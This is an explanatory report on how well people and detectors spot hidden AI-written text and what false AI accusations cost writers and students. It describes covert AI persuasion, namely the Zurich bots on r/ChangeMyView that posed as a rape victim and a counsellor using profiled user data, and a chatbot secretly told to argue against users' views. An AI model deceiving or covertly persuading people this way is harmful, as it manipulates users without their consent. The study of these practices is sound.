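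The NeurIPS organisers argue that authors should bear the burden of proof because those who use AI heavily but responsibly often look the same as those who let it do the thinking, and volunteer reviewers shouldn't have to tell them apart. This is a reasonable argument for asking authors to keep records, but a less convincing one for denying an appeal to those who did.

Individual reviewers can also act on their suspicions. People who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They need reasonable grounds and must know the limits of their evidence, but they don't have to meet a fixed standard of evidence. The statement doesn't condone breaking a confidentiality agreement by uploading a manuscript to an outside detector, so many reviewers may have to rely on their own impression of the prose. One refusal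 does little harm to an honest author, but many refusals could delay a paper without the author learning why.

### Admissions essays

Peer reviewers at least discuss their suspicions with an area chair, whereas admissions officers can simply give a suspect essay a lower mark. Isley and colleagues found that their five officers were moderately good at spotting AI essays, and also studied what the officers did when they suspected AI use.

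The researchers studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Applicants had to write their essays themselves, and from 2023 they also had to confirm that they hadn't used generative AI. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. The figure was 69.3% for international applicants and 38.6% for Americans.

AI seems to have improved the essays, especially their grammar, style and clarity, but applicants who used it were less likely to get in. After adjusting for about 400 facts about each applicant, the researchers estimated that each flagged essay in the 2023 and 2024 cycles lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for a typical AI user, who submitted 2.3 such essays. Adjusting for essay quality as well raised the latter estimate to about 6 points.

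The admissions office hadn't run any essays through a detector, so any penalty for AI use must have come from officers reading the essays. But the applicants who used AI may also have been weaker in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

The experiment with the five officers gives more direct evidence. The officers rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI, both on six-point scales. For every step towards "very likely AI", the quality rating was about 0.12 points lower, or about 0.6 points across the whole scale, even after the researchers adjusted for GPTZero's label and a language model's assessment of quality. GPTZero's label made no clear difference to the quality rating once the researchers accounted for the officers' suspicions.

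The officers therefore gave lower marks when they suspected AI use, whether or not GPTZero also flagged the text. If suspicion caused the lower marks, a wrongly suspected writer would lose about as much as a suspected AI user, while an AI user who aroused no suspicion would lose nothing. The penalty would still fall more often on people who had used AI, because the officers were better than chance at spotting it.

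However, the officers may have disliked an essay first and then decided that AI had written it. The researchers tried to allow for this by adjusting for quality, but their automated score explained only about half of the variation in the officers' average ratings. Dullness that the score didn't measure could both lower an essay's mark and make it look like AI. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving officers the same essays, randomly labelled as written by a person or by a model.

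## Model influence that audiences did not notice

The publicly known cases of hidden AI use are the ones somebody caught, so counting them can't show what share audiences catch. If readers exposed 50 AI-written novels in a year, there might have been 60 such novels or 5,000, and the list of exposed books would be the same.

There are three ways around this selection problem. Researchers can plant AI items and see whether anyone notices, or run a detector over a whole collection, including the items nobody suspected. Sometimes a person or company that knows about the AI use discloses it later.

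### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich planted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the researchers didn't ask its moderators for permission.

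The team's draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains the method. Software selected posts that a model could answer without recent news and randomly assigned each one to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** the models also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
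- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on past comments that had earned deltas, wrote the reply.

For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. An account then posted that reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers say they reviewed every comment to make sure it was harmless.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for people replying directly to a post. The comparison favours the models, since each AI reply was the best of 16 and the human figure includes careless replies. The team also discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* objects that the study had no controls for trolls or other bots. A delta also doesn't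 show that the new opinion lasted. The replies were probably persuasive by the forum's standards, but the results don't justify calling them "six times as persuasive as humans".

The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team started 34 accounts. Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, which hid their posts from other members. The other 13 carried on, posting 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that received about 7,000.

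### What the forum's members noticed

According to the draft, members "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". If so, no member publicly identified one in four months. But the draft doesn't say how the researchers checked, and some members may have kept their suspicions to themselves. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they reassured members that discussing the fake accounts wouldn't break the forum's Rule 3, so members may have thought that the rules normally forbade such accusations. Members could still have reported a suspicious account privately, but the moderators' announcement mentions no such reports and says the moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers.

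Even a skilled reader would have had trouble picking out the experiment's comments. At 15 a day, they made up about one in 470 of the forum's comments. If they were the only AI comments there, a member who caught 90% of AI comments and wrongly flagged only 1% of human ones would have been right about 16% of the time when flagging a comment.

Reddit did better than its users, banning 62% of the accounts, but this didn't end the experiment. The reports don't explain what triggered the bans, and a new account that posts long comments every day can look like spam whether a person or a model writes them.

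Some clues that the comments were AI-written emerged once people could read them together. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments, using a language model to label the tactics in each. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. About 75% appealed to an outside source, and 93% contained disagreement or correction. Earlier studies had found that most human replies on the forum made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the AI comments with human ones from the same discussions, so some of the difference may come from the topics.

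The 1,532 AI comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so a member reading one discussion would usually have seen only one of them. A confident reply with a personal story and a citation isn't suspicious by itself. The pattern is visible only to someone who has a reason to collect the comments, and here the researchers' disclosure gave people that reason.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed the forum's members on 26 April. Their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. It also alleges that the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" their ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without consulting the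 commission.

The researchers argued that the study was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Ho quotes their argument that a study with consent can't show how people behave when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them, as they wouldn't in a malicious campaign. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

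The university formally warned the lead researcher. At first it also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. Swissinfo reports that a data protection official was also concerned about user profiling.

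Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work without that trust.

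The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving its members. This is a good answer to the claim that only a secret experiment could measure persuasion, but it is less helpful for measuring detection, because the members never saw the models' arguments. One reader of the Retraction Watch article suggested asking members for general consent to deceptive research. Members who had consented would be more alert than usual, so the test would probably overstate how much they normally notice.

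### Sweeps of novels, newspapers and Reddit

Sweeping texts with a detector requires no deception, but the results depend on the detector's accuracy. Nobody has independent knowledge of how the books, articles or comments in the following studies were written, so the figures are estimates of how much text a particular program classifies as machine-made.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of novels, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They randomly sampled self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding listings with almost no sales. They ran the full text of 14,419 books through Pangram and matched each book to daily Amazon sales figures from a large publisher. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

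Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20% of the books, which the researchers classed as "substantial" AI text. Another 17.1% had some flagged text but no more than a quarter. The books with substantial AI text earned 12.1% of sales from pre-orders to 90 days after release. Their share of the sample's quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. This figure doesn't apply to all novels sold, because the sample leaves out older books and nearly all traditionally published ones.

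These books made up 10% of the best-selling 5% of the sample, and the most successful one sold 80,431 copies in a year.

The 20% figure is more reliable than the 17.1%. Pangram's own evaluation gives a false positive rate of 0.04%, but a novel contains hundreds of passages, and a single flagged passage was enough to move a book out of the "no AI text" group. If each passage in a human-written novel of 270 passages had an independent 0.04% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 10%. Many of the lightly flagged books could therefore be entirely human-written. Independent errors at this rate would almost never affect a quarter of a novel, though errors within one book may not be independent.

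The researchers also counted as AI text every passage that Pangram didn't label as human-written, which could include a person's prose that a model had edited. So "substantial AI text" doesn't always mean that a model wrote a quarter of the novel. When they raised the cut-off to half the text, 15% of the books still exceeded it.

Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't study reviews, so their sweep doesn't measure how many readers noticed the AI text. Some buyers may have complained about it, as a few of Dibia's Amazon reviewers did, and others may have suspected it and kept reading. Still, 2,880 books in this sample alone had substantial AI text, and only a handful of self-published novels have become public scandals. Unless Pangram is badly wrong about fiction, most such books never set off a public dispute.

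Newspapers show a similar gap between AI use and public exposure. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* ran Pangram on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled about 9% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the authors and 94% of the publishers had not disclosed any AI use. By contrast, the invented summer reading list caused an international scandal within days.

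Pangram's errors are unlikely to explain most of the 9%. GPTZero disagreed with about a fifth of Pangram's flags, but even if GPTZero was right in all those cases, the share would be about 7%.

AI text was more common in small local papers and in subjects such as weather and technology. Weather reports have to be formulaic, so readers have little chance of recognising a machine's style in them. But opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely to contain flagged text as news articles in the same papers, and prominent public figures had signed many of them. These pieces are meant to persuade, and readers assume that the argument is that of the person who signed it. A flag can't show whether a model supplied the argument or only the wording.

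The evidence from Reddit is weaker. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) analysed about 9 million comments from 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024, excluding short comments because detectors are less reliable on them. AI text was rare overall but reached 6.3% in r/askscience and 7.7% in a men's fashion forum in July 2023. The highest monthly share was 8.5%, in r/teenagers. The share never exceeded 1.3% in political forums.

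La Cava and colleagues used Fast-DetectGPT, the free detector that did much worse in later tests than its developers had reported. They counted a comment as AI only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 99%. Lowering this threshold to 95% doubled the estimate, so the result is a rough guide at best. In most communities, AI text first rose around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which is reassuring. But in r/teenagers the detector was already flagging comments before then, many of them repetitive and unpunctuated. The researchers attribute these comments to older text generators. They could also be human spam, in which case the highest peak in the study consists partly of false positives.

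Reddit users didn't seem to penalise the flagged comments where the researchers could compare votes. The researchers found a clear difference in 26 of the 102 combinations of community and month they tested, and the flagged comments scored higher in 25 of those. But upvotes can't show whether people failed to notice the AI text or didn't mind it.

### Authors and companies that disclosed it later

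The South African romance writer known as Coral Hart is the best-known author to have volunteered that she uses AI. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that Hart has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names. *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Hart uses ChatGPT, Claude and Grok for different parts of the work. According to a machine-written summary in The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), a human proofreader checks the drafts for "AI tells".

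The pen names also hide how fast Hart publishes. A reader who saw one author release four novels a week would have good reason to suspect AI, but only someone who knows that the 21 names belong to one person would see that pace. If Hart divided the books evenly, each name would have published about 18 in 20 months, or slightly less than one a month. Hart says that some human authors hire more than a dozen ghostwriters to keep up with Amazon's demand for frequent releases, so a monthly novel wouldn't stand out in this market.

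Hart has a reason to exaggerate her output, since a high figure helps advertise her courses on writing with AI and the software she is launching for authors. Her sales figures also vary a lot. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report from early 2026 of roughly 50,000 copies sold in a year, while the summary in The Straits Times gives more than a million books in total.

Hart has disclosed her method but not the pen names she sells under, so most of her readers still can't tell whether they have read one of her AI novels. She advises other authors not to disclose AI use because, she says, those who do face abuse, including death threats. If many writers agree with her, voluntary disclosures will reveal only a small part of what audiences missed.

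Companies that run AI models can also reveal hidden AI use, because they have records that audiences never see. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names.

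Some of the Russian claims spread so far that officials denied what the documents said, but it was OpenAI that exposed the model's part in producing the documents. The editors who ran the Iranian articles seem to have believed the invented journalists were real.

These cases don't show that audiences are always fooled. The Iranian campaign's AI-written comments on social media drew little attention, so few people may have read them. OpenAI also chose which campaigns to announce, and it can see only what happens on its own service, not what operators do with freely downloadable models on their own computers.

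### When the user writes the words

A model can influence people without writing anything that an audience could identify. For example, a writing assistant that suggests the next few words can steer an essay even though the user decides what to keep. Readers then see the user's real opinion, even if the assistant helped form it.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant, based on GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, and their own views also moved towards its side in a survey afterwards. Many didn't recognise that the assistant was biased.

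Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the same idea on other social and political issues in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of the bias. Warning them before or after they wrote didn't remove the effect. This is a serious problem for disclosure rules, which assume that people can protect themselves once they know.

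In both studies, however, the researchers chose the topic and all participants had to write about it. The studies show what a biased assistant can do when the topic comes up, but not how often it comes up in ordinary use.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested influence under more normal conditions, though with a chatbot instead of a writing assistant. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation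 about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The hidden instructions had little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to follow them. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people using it never saw the topic mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the service to create more opportunities. Even among people who received the hidden argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark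 is much weaker than a sustained argument. The chatbot's sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition.

The result is good news about this method, but the researchers tested only one issue and a deliberately restrained instruction. They didn't try training a model to be more persuasive, which a company could do. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more guarded than ordinary users.

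### Why one person can't see a small push

On average, participants in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations means that a random member of the hidden-persuasion group would give a higher rating than a random member of the control group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This difference is too small to tell from one person's rating which of the two chatbots that person had. For the open conversation, the corresponding figure would be about 86%.

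A simple example shows why individual experience contains so little evidence. Suppose that a neutral chatbot favours one side of an issue in 50% of its answers and a biased one does so in 52%. Over n conversations, the bias adds 0.02 × n answers for that side on average. The number also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 × √n. The size of the bias relative to chance is therefore:

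bias / chance variation = (0.02 × n) / (0.5 × √n) = 0.04 × √n

For someone who has 20 conversations about the issue, the ratio of the bias's effect to chance variation is about 0.18, because the bias adds less than half an answer while chance typically changes the total by about two. Over 10,000 conversations, the same bias is obvious, because it adds 200 answers while chance variation is only about 50, a ratio of 4.

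Real users have even less evidence to judge by. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people whose chatbot argued for basic income had an average of three conversations about the subject over eight weeks, and those whose chatbot argued against it had 1.8. A remark about basic income can be reasonable in a conversation about losing a job, and without a neutral chatbot for comparison, users couldn't know whether an unmodified one would have made it.

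Asking people whether their opinions have changed wouldn't help much either. The researchers surveyed participants every week and never detected a difference between the groups. Even the final survey of 2,566 people barely detected the shift, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The one-point change in the hypothetical vote was too small to distinguish from no change, but if it was real, it would amount to 10,000 votes among a million users.

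Pooling users' conversations would reduce the role of chance, but people ask different questions, which might explain any difference in the answers. Velez and colleagues instead suggest that independent auditors send a chatbot the same prompts over time and look for changes in its answers. An auditor can repeat a prompt thousands of times and doesn't have to notice anything suspicious in a single reply. Users have sometimes spotted blatant changes themselves.

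## The harm done by false accusations

Audiences seem to miss most hidden AI use, but they also accuse people who used none. A wrongly accused person can lose work, marks or readers, and has trouble mounting a defence because it requires proving that they didn't use AI. An accuser can sometimes point to a leftover prompt or an invented source, but ordinary human prose contains nothing a machine couldn't also have written. In May 2026 one writer complained that people were "demanding proof of something that can't be proven", according to To Vima's *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn’t Use AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* report.

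Making an accusation takes almost no effort. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, describes people who paste an article into a detector and post the score to shame the writer. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* reports conflicts between friends and even death threats over real or suspected AI use. Suing over an accusation is rarely practical. The publishing analyst Jane Friedman points out in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026) that a case takes years and a lot of money, and that the author would face a "very bruising process of discovery", in which the other side can demand private files.

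### Perceptual harms

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) defines perceptual harms as those that occur when the appearance of AI use leads people to treat social groups differently, whether or not anyone used AI. Most of the harm the researchers found fell equally on everyone, so the definition excludes it.

They ran three online experiments, with 334, 334 and 272 American adults. Participants reviewed profiles of invented freelance marketing writers, each with a name, a photo and a sample press release. Each participant saw four profiles, two from each group being compared, and rated how likely the sample was to be AI-generated, how good it was, and how likely they would be to hire the writer.

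People wrote all the press releases. To arouse suspicion, the researchers edited half of them by hand, adding wordy sentences and replacing common words with rarer ones, so that "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers". Participants gave a verdict of "AI" 35–42% of the time, and every such verdict was a false positive. Ordinary readers would probably make this mistake less often, because the researchers had told participants that the freelancers might have used AI.

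| Groups compared | Share suspected of AI use | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% | Unlikely (p = 0.037) |
| White and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% | Easily (p = 0.405) |
| East Asian and White men | 42.0% and 35.1% | Unlikely at first (p < 0.029), but easily after adjusting for writing style (p = 0.261) |

Men drew more suspicion than women only when the text had the AI-like edits. Kadoma and colleagues suggest that participants saw men as keener on technology and may have assumed that writers with East Asian names needed help with English. The results give little support to the idea that suspicion falls mainly on marginalised groups.

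Ratings for every group were much lower when participants suspected AI use. Participants put their likelihood of hiring a writer at around 70–80 out of 100 when they were confident that a person had written the sample, and at about 40 when they were confident that AI had. At the same level of suspicion, the researchers found no clear differences between groups in quality ratings or hiring. But they didn't assign suspicion at random, so some participants may have disliked a sample first and then blamed AI, as Isley's admissions officers may have done. The hiring decisions were also hypothetical.

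Participants, like other readers, disagreed about whether grammar mistakes were a sign of AI or human writing, so a writer couldn't have satisfied everyone by proofreading more or less carefully.

### Autistic, non-native and Black writers

There is little later research on particular groups. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums with similar personal stories. A detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autistic forums as AI-generated, and 1.5% of those from the general forums. When they cut the longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

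The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only four or five extra flags per thousand posts. It may understate the real gap, because some people in the general forums are autistic and some in the autism forums aren't. But the two groups wrote about different subjects, and the detector was built in 2019 for GPT-2, a much older model. The test also involved no human readers, so it can't show whether people are more suspicious of autistic writers.

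The leading detectors seem to have become a good deal better at judging non-native writers' work since 2023, but readers may still be biased against these writers. *Writing by neurodivergent and ESL writers often mislabeled AI-generated* (Chaedrol, 2026) summarises a magazine article in which Emma Alpern suggests that English learners pick up a formal, unemotional style that readers now associate with chatbots. This is plausible, but it is a journalist's theory rather than a measured result.

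Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. That seems to conflict with Kadoma's experiment, where Black freelancers drew no more suspicion than white ones. Both results could be right, because a teacher who knows a class can choose whose work to check, while Kadoma's participants had to judge every profile. However, the survey relies on teenagers' own accounts, and some who said they were falsely accused may have used AI.

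### Students who overturned an accusation

In November 2024 Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, received a zero for an essay on which a university tutor had helped him. Turnitin, a program that checks student work, had given the essay an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. The university's academic integrity officer still found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

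The professor then emailed Newby to say that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, and encouraged Newby to object. Newby appealed, but the same officer heard the appeal and rejected it. In January 2026, Judge Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber, 2026). The judge held that the professor's email undermined the charge, and that the university had ignored the other two detector results and denied Newby an adviser and a meaningful appeal.

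Marber ruled on the university's reasoning and procedure, not on who wrote Orion Newby's essay. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* incorrectly reports that the court found he hadn't used AI. The case is strong evidence that the process was unfair, but much weaker evidence that Turnitin was wrong, because the detectors disagreed and nobody tested which was more accurate.

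The original penalty was small, but CBS News says Newby's parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second offence could mean expulsion. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that most students couldn't spend "six figures" on such a defence. The ruling came 14 months after the charge.

An accusation can also harm a student who is later cleared. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reports the case of Madeleine, a final-year nursing student at Australian Catholic University who was on a placement when the university emailed to accuse her of using AI. It took six months to clear her. In the meantime her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate job.

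Students told Bergin that they had to prove their innocence, and staff asked some of them for notes and internet search histories. A paramedic student produced dozens of pages of evidence to answer a Turnitin report that had flagged 84% of his essay. Turnitin warns customers not to punish students based on its score alone. The university says it immediately dismissed any case in which the Turnitin report was the only evidence, but documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC suggest that it regularly relied on the report alone. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

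The university dismissed about a quarter of all misconduct referrals in 2024. We can't treat that as the rate of false accusations, because some students whose cases were dismissed may have cheated, and some innocent students may have accepted a penalty to end the process.

Curtis and White (2026), in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, surveyed 22 Australian students whose universities had investigated them for academic misconduct. More than half reported extremely severe anxiety during the investigation, and only three had normal scores for depression, anxiety and stress. Students reported more distress when the investigation took longer. The sample is tiny, includes guilty students and covers all kinds of misconduct, but innocent students go through the same investigation.

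### How suspicion spreads to everyone

General suspicion can also harm people who are never accused. A reader might be willing to pay $12 for a human-written novel and nothing for an AI-written one, but be unable to tell them apart. If a third of new novels were AI-written, that reader should offer only $8 for any of them, so every human novelist would lose $4 a copy because of other people's AI use.

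Some readers now refuse to read anything published after 2022, according to a summary by 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology) of a November 2026 report in *WIRED*. The novelist Andrea Bartz told *WIRED* that some writers had received many bad reviews on Goodreads just because their books "read like AI".

One remedy would be for people who use AI to say so, leaving everyone else above suspicion, but people who disclose AI use lose trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on professors, analysts, creative workers and others, and found that people who disclosed AI use were consistently trusted less than those who didn't, even when the disclosure was worded more softly. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the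 result. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use. Whether it pays to keep quiet therefore depends on the chance of exposure:

silence pays if: chance of exposure × cost of exposure < cost of disclosure

If a writer loses twice as much trust by being exposed as by disclosing AI use, staying silent loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. Very few of the self-published novels that Pangram flagged have become public scandals, so most of their authors had little reason to disclose. Wall argues that distrust of writers "further pushes AI use into secrecy".

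### Writing to avoid suspicion

Writers who haven't used AI are changing their prose too. The Reuters Institute describes people who add typos or mannerisms on purpose. In *Show Your Receipts* (2026), the novelist Maureen Avis recalls spending two years unlearning the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction, which she had used happily in 2019. She cites a Pew study that found the construction nearly tripled on the web from 2023 but remained rare, so she gave up a harmless habit to avoid a fairly weak sign of AI use.

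Such changes can also make writing worse. In an unverified story on Bartz's newsletter, *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?*, a student's thesis scored over 80% on an AI checker, and the student's own revisions raised the score to over 90%. A drastically simplified version scored 18%, but the university then rejected the thesis for poor writing. Bartz has a different problem with her next novel, *Delete Your Account*. She told *WIRED* that she worries a detector will flag its invented chatbot conversations, which she wrote to sound like AI.

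Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested how a warning affects writers who have a chatbot available. Twenty-one people, many of them graduate students, wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work. Twelve saw a notice that a detector would scan their submission, and the other nine didn't. Tabach then showed 251 volunteers pairs of pieces, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. The volunteers, recruited through Reddit advertisements, LinkedIn, Instagram and Tabach's own contacts, had no particular expertise. Nobody told them that both writers had access to the same chatbot.

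They chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time in 1,999 comparisons. Tabach calculates that this is very unlikely to be chance, but the calculation treats the choices as independent when they all concerned the same 41 pieces. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and without that person's two pieces the figure drops to 52.1%. Tabach found no measurable difference between the groups in vocabulary, sentence length, contractions or use of "I". The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a warning makes writing seem more human. It also can't show how honest writers change their style, because most participants had copied heavily from the chatbot.

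### Drafts, labels and recording software

Sam Illingworth, in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (2026), advises writers to keep a record of how they work, which can take as little as twenty minutes to start. Friedman doubts this will help. Writers can give a chatbot their notes and early drafts and then work through the plot and pacing with it, so someone who used AI heavily can still have a thick file of drafts. Keeping drafts can even hurt a writer, since the AI traces that Boréal found were in early versions of Orélien's novel.

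How much drafts help depends on how many AI users could also produce them. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 50% chance that a book is AI-written. If 90% of honest authors and 30% of AI users could show convincing drafts, seeing them should lower that chance to 25%. If 80% of AI users could show them, it would fall only to 47%. Friedman argues that AI use is moving towards the second situation. Drafts may still persuade some people, as they did in Nazir's case, so an author who has them anyway has a good reason to keep them.

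In March 2026 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, launched Human Authored, a scheme that lets authors and publishers declare that a person wrote a book, according to Awfully Big Blog Adventure (2026). An honest author can cite the declaration, and a dishonest one might hesitate to sign it, but the scheme can't stop people from signing falsely. The organiser of an earlier scheme acknowledged this problem in Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* (2023), saying "I cannot control if people lie". That scheme checked whether authors had a genuine social media presence, which may show that an author is a real person but doesn't show how they write.

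Other services test the text itself. Jane Friedman notes that one of them, Verify My Writing, uses Pangram. Its certificate may reassure readers, but it can't help an author whom Pangram has wrongly flagged, because the service would flag the text again.

Programs such as Workings, Blindproof and Human Ink are meant to document the writing process. Between them, they log typing and revisions, and some store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. A dated hash can prove that an exact text existed by a certain day. That would be excellent evidence of human authorship for a text from 2015, but it can't clear one from 2026, because a chatbot could have written it the day before.

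A typing log can't settle whether someone used AI either, because it shows which keys they pressed and when, but not where the words came from. A person can have a chatbot write a chapter on a phone and then type it into the recorded document. At 40 words a minute, copying a 90,000-word novel would take about 38 hours, far less work than writing one. Steady typing with few corrections might look suspicious, but the copyist could add pauses and mistakes. Max Spero of Pangram told *WIRED* that automatic typing programs can also fake the process. Spero sells a competing kind of evidence, but the developer of ObraVera, another typing-log tool, also admits that it can't confirm whether AI generated a text.

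The same software can fail honest writers, who may move between documents or dictate, as Nazir says he does. Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, objects to making authors prove they are human at all. If these tools became standard, an author who declined to use one might look guilty. The Guild opposes making them compulsory.

### Genuine evidence dismissed as AI

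Uncertainty about what is AI-generated hurts innocent writers, but it can also protect people who have done something wrong. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, and this claim becomes more believable as fakes become more common. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can win back support by calling true stories about them fake. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real political scandals and then saw invented responses from the politicians. When the scandal was reported in text, calling the story fake won back more support than apologising or staying silent, but it largely failed when there was video. The experiments covered claims of misinformation in general, not only claims about AI. They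 also predate today's video generators, so video may now offer less protection against such lies.

Crowds that are too ready to call things AI make it easier to lie that something real is AI-generated. Members of r/RealOrAI wrongly suspected about a third of real items, so they would often have supported such a lie. False accusations against writers similarly make it easier for an author who did use AI to deny it, because the author can point to innocent people whom detectors or readers wrongly accused.

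### Whether accusations deter deception

Defenders of public accusation can argue that some harm is worth accepting if fear of exposure keeps other people honest. The closest evidence comes from plagiarism. Tabach cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% over successive year groups after the school introduced detection software and penalties. At the University of Botswana, a warning about Turnitin was followed by a much smaller fall, from 20.5% to 16.2%. Other changes at the same time could have contributed to both falls. Plagiarism is also easier to police than hidden AI use, because students know what they must not do and an accuser can produce the copied source.

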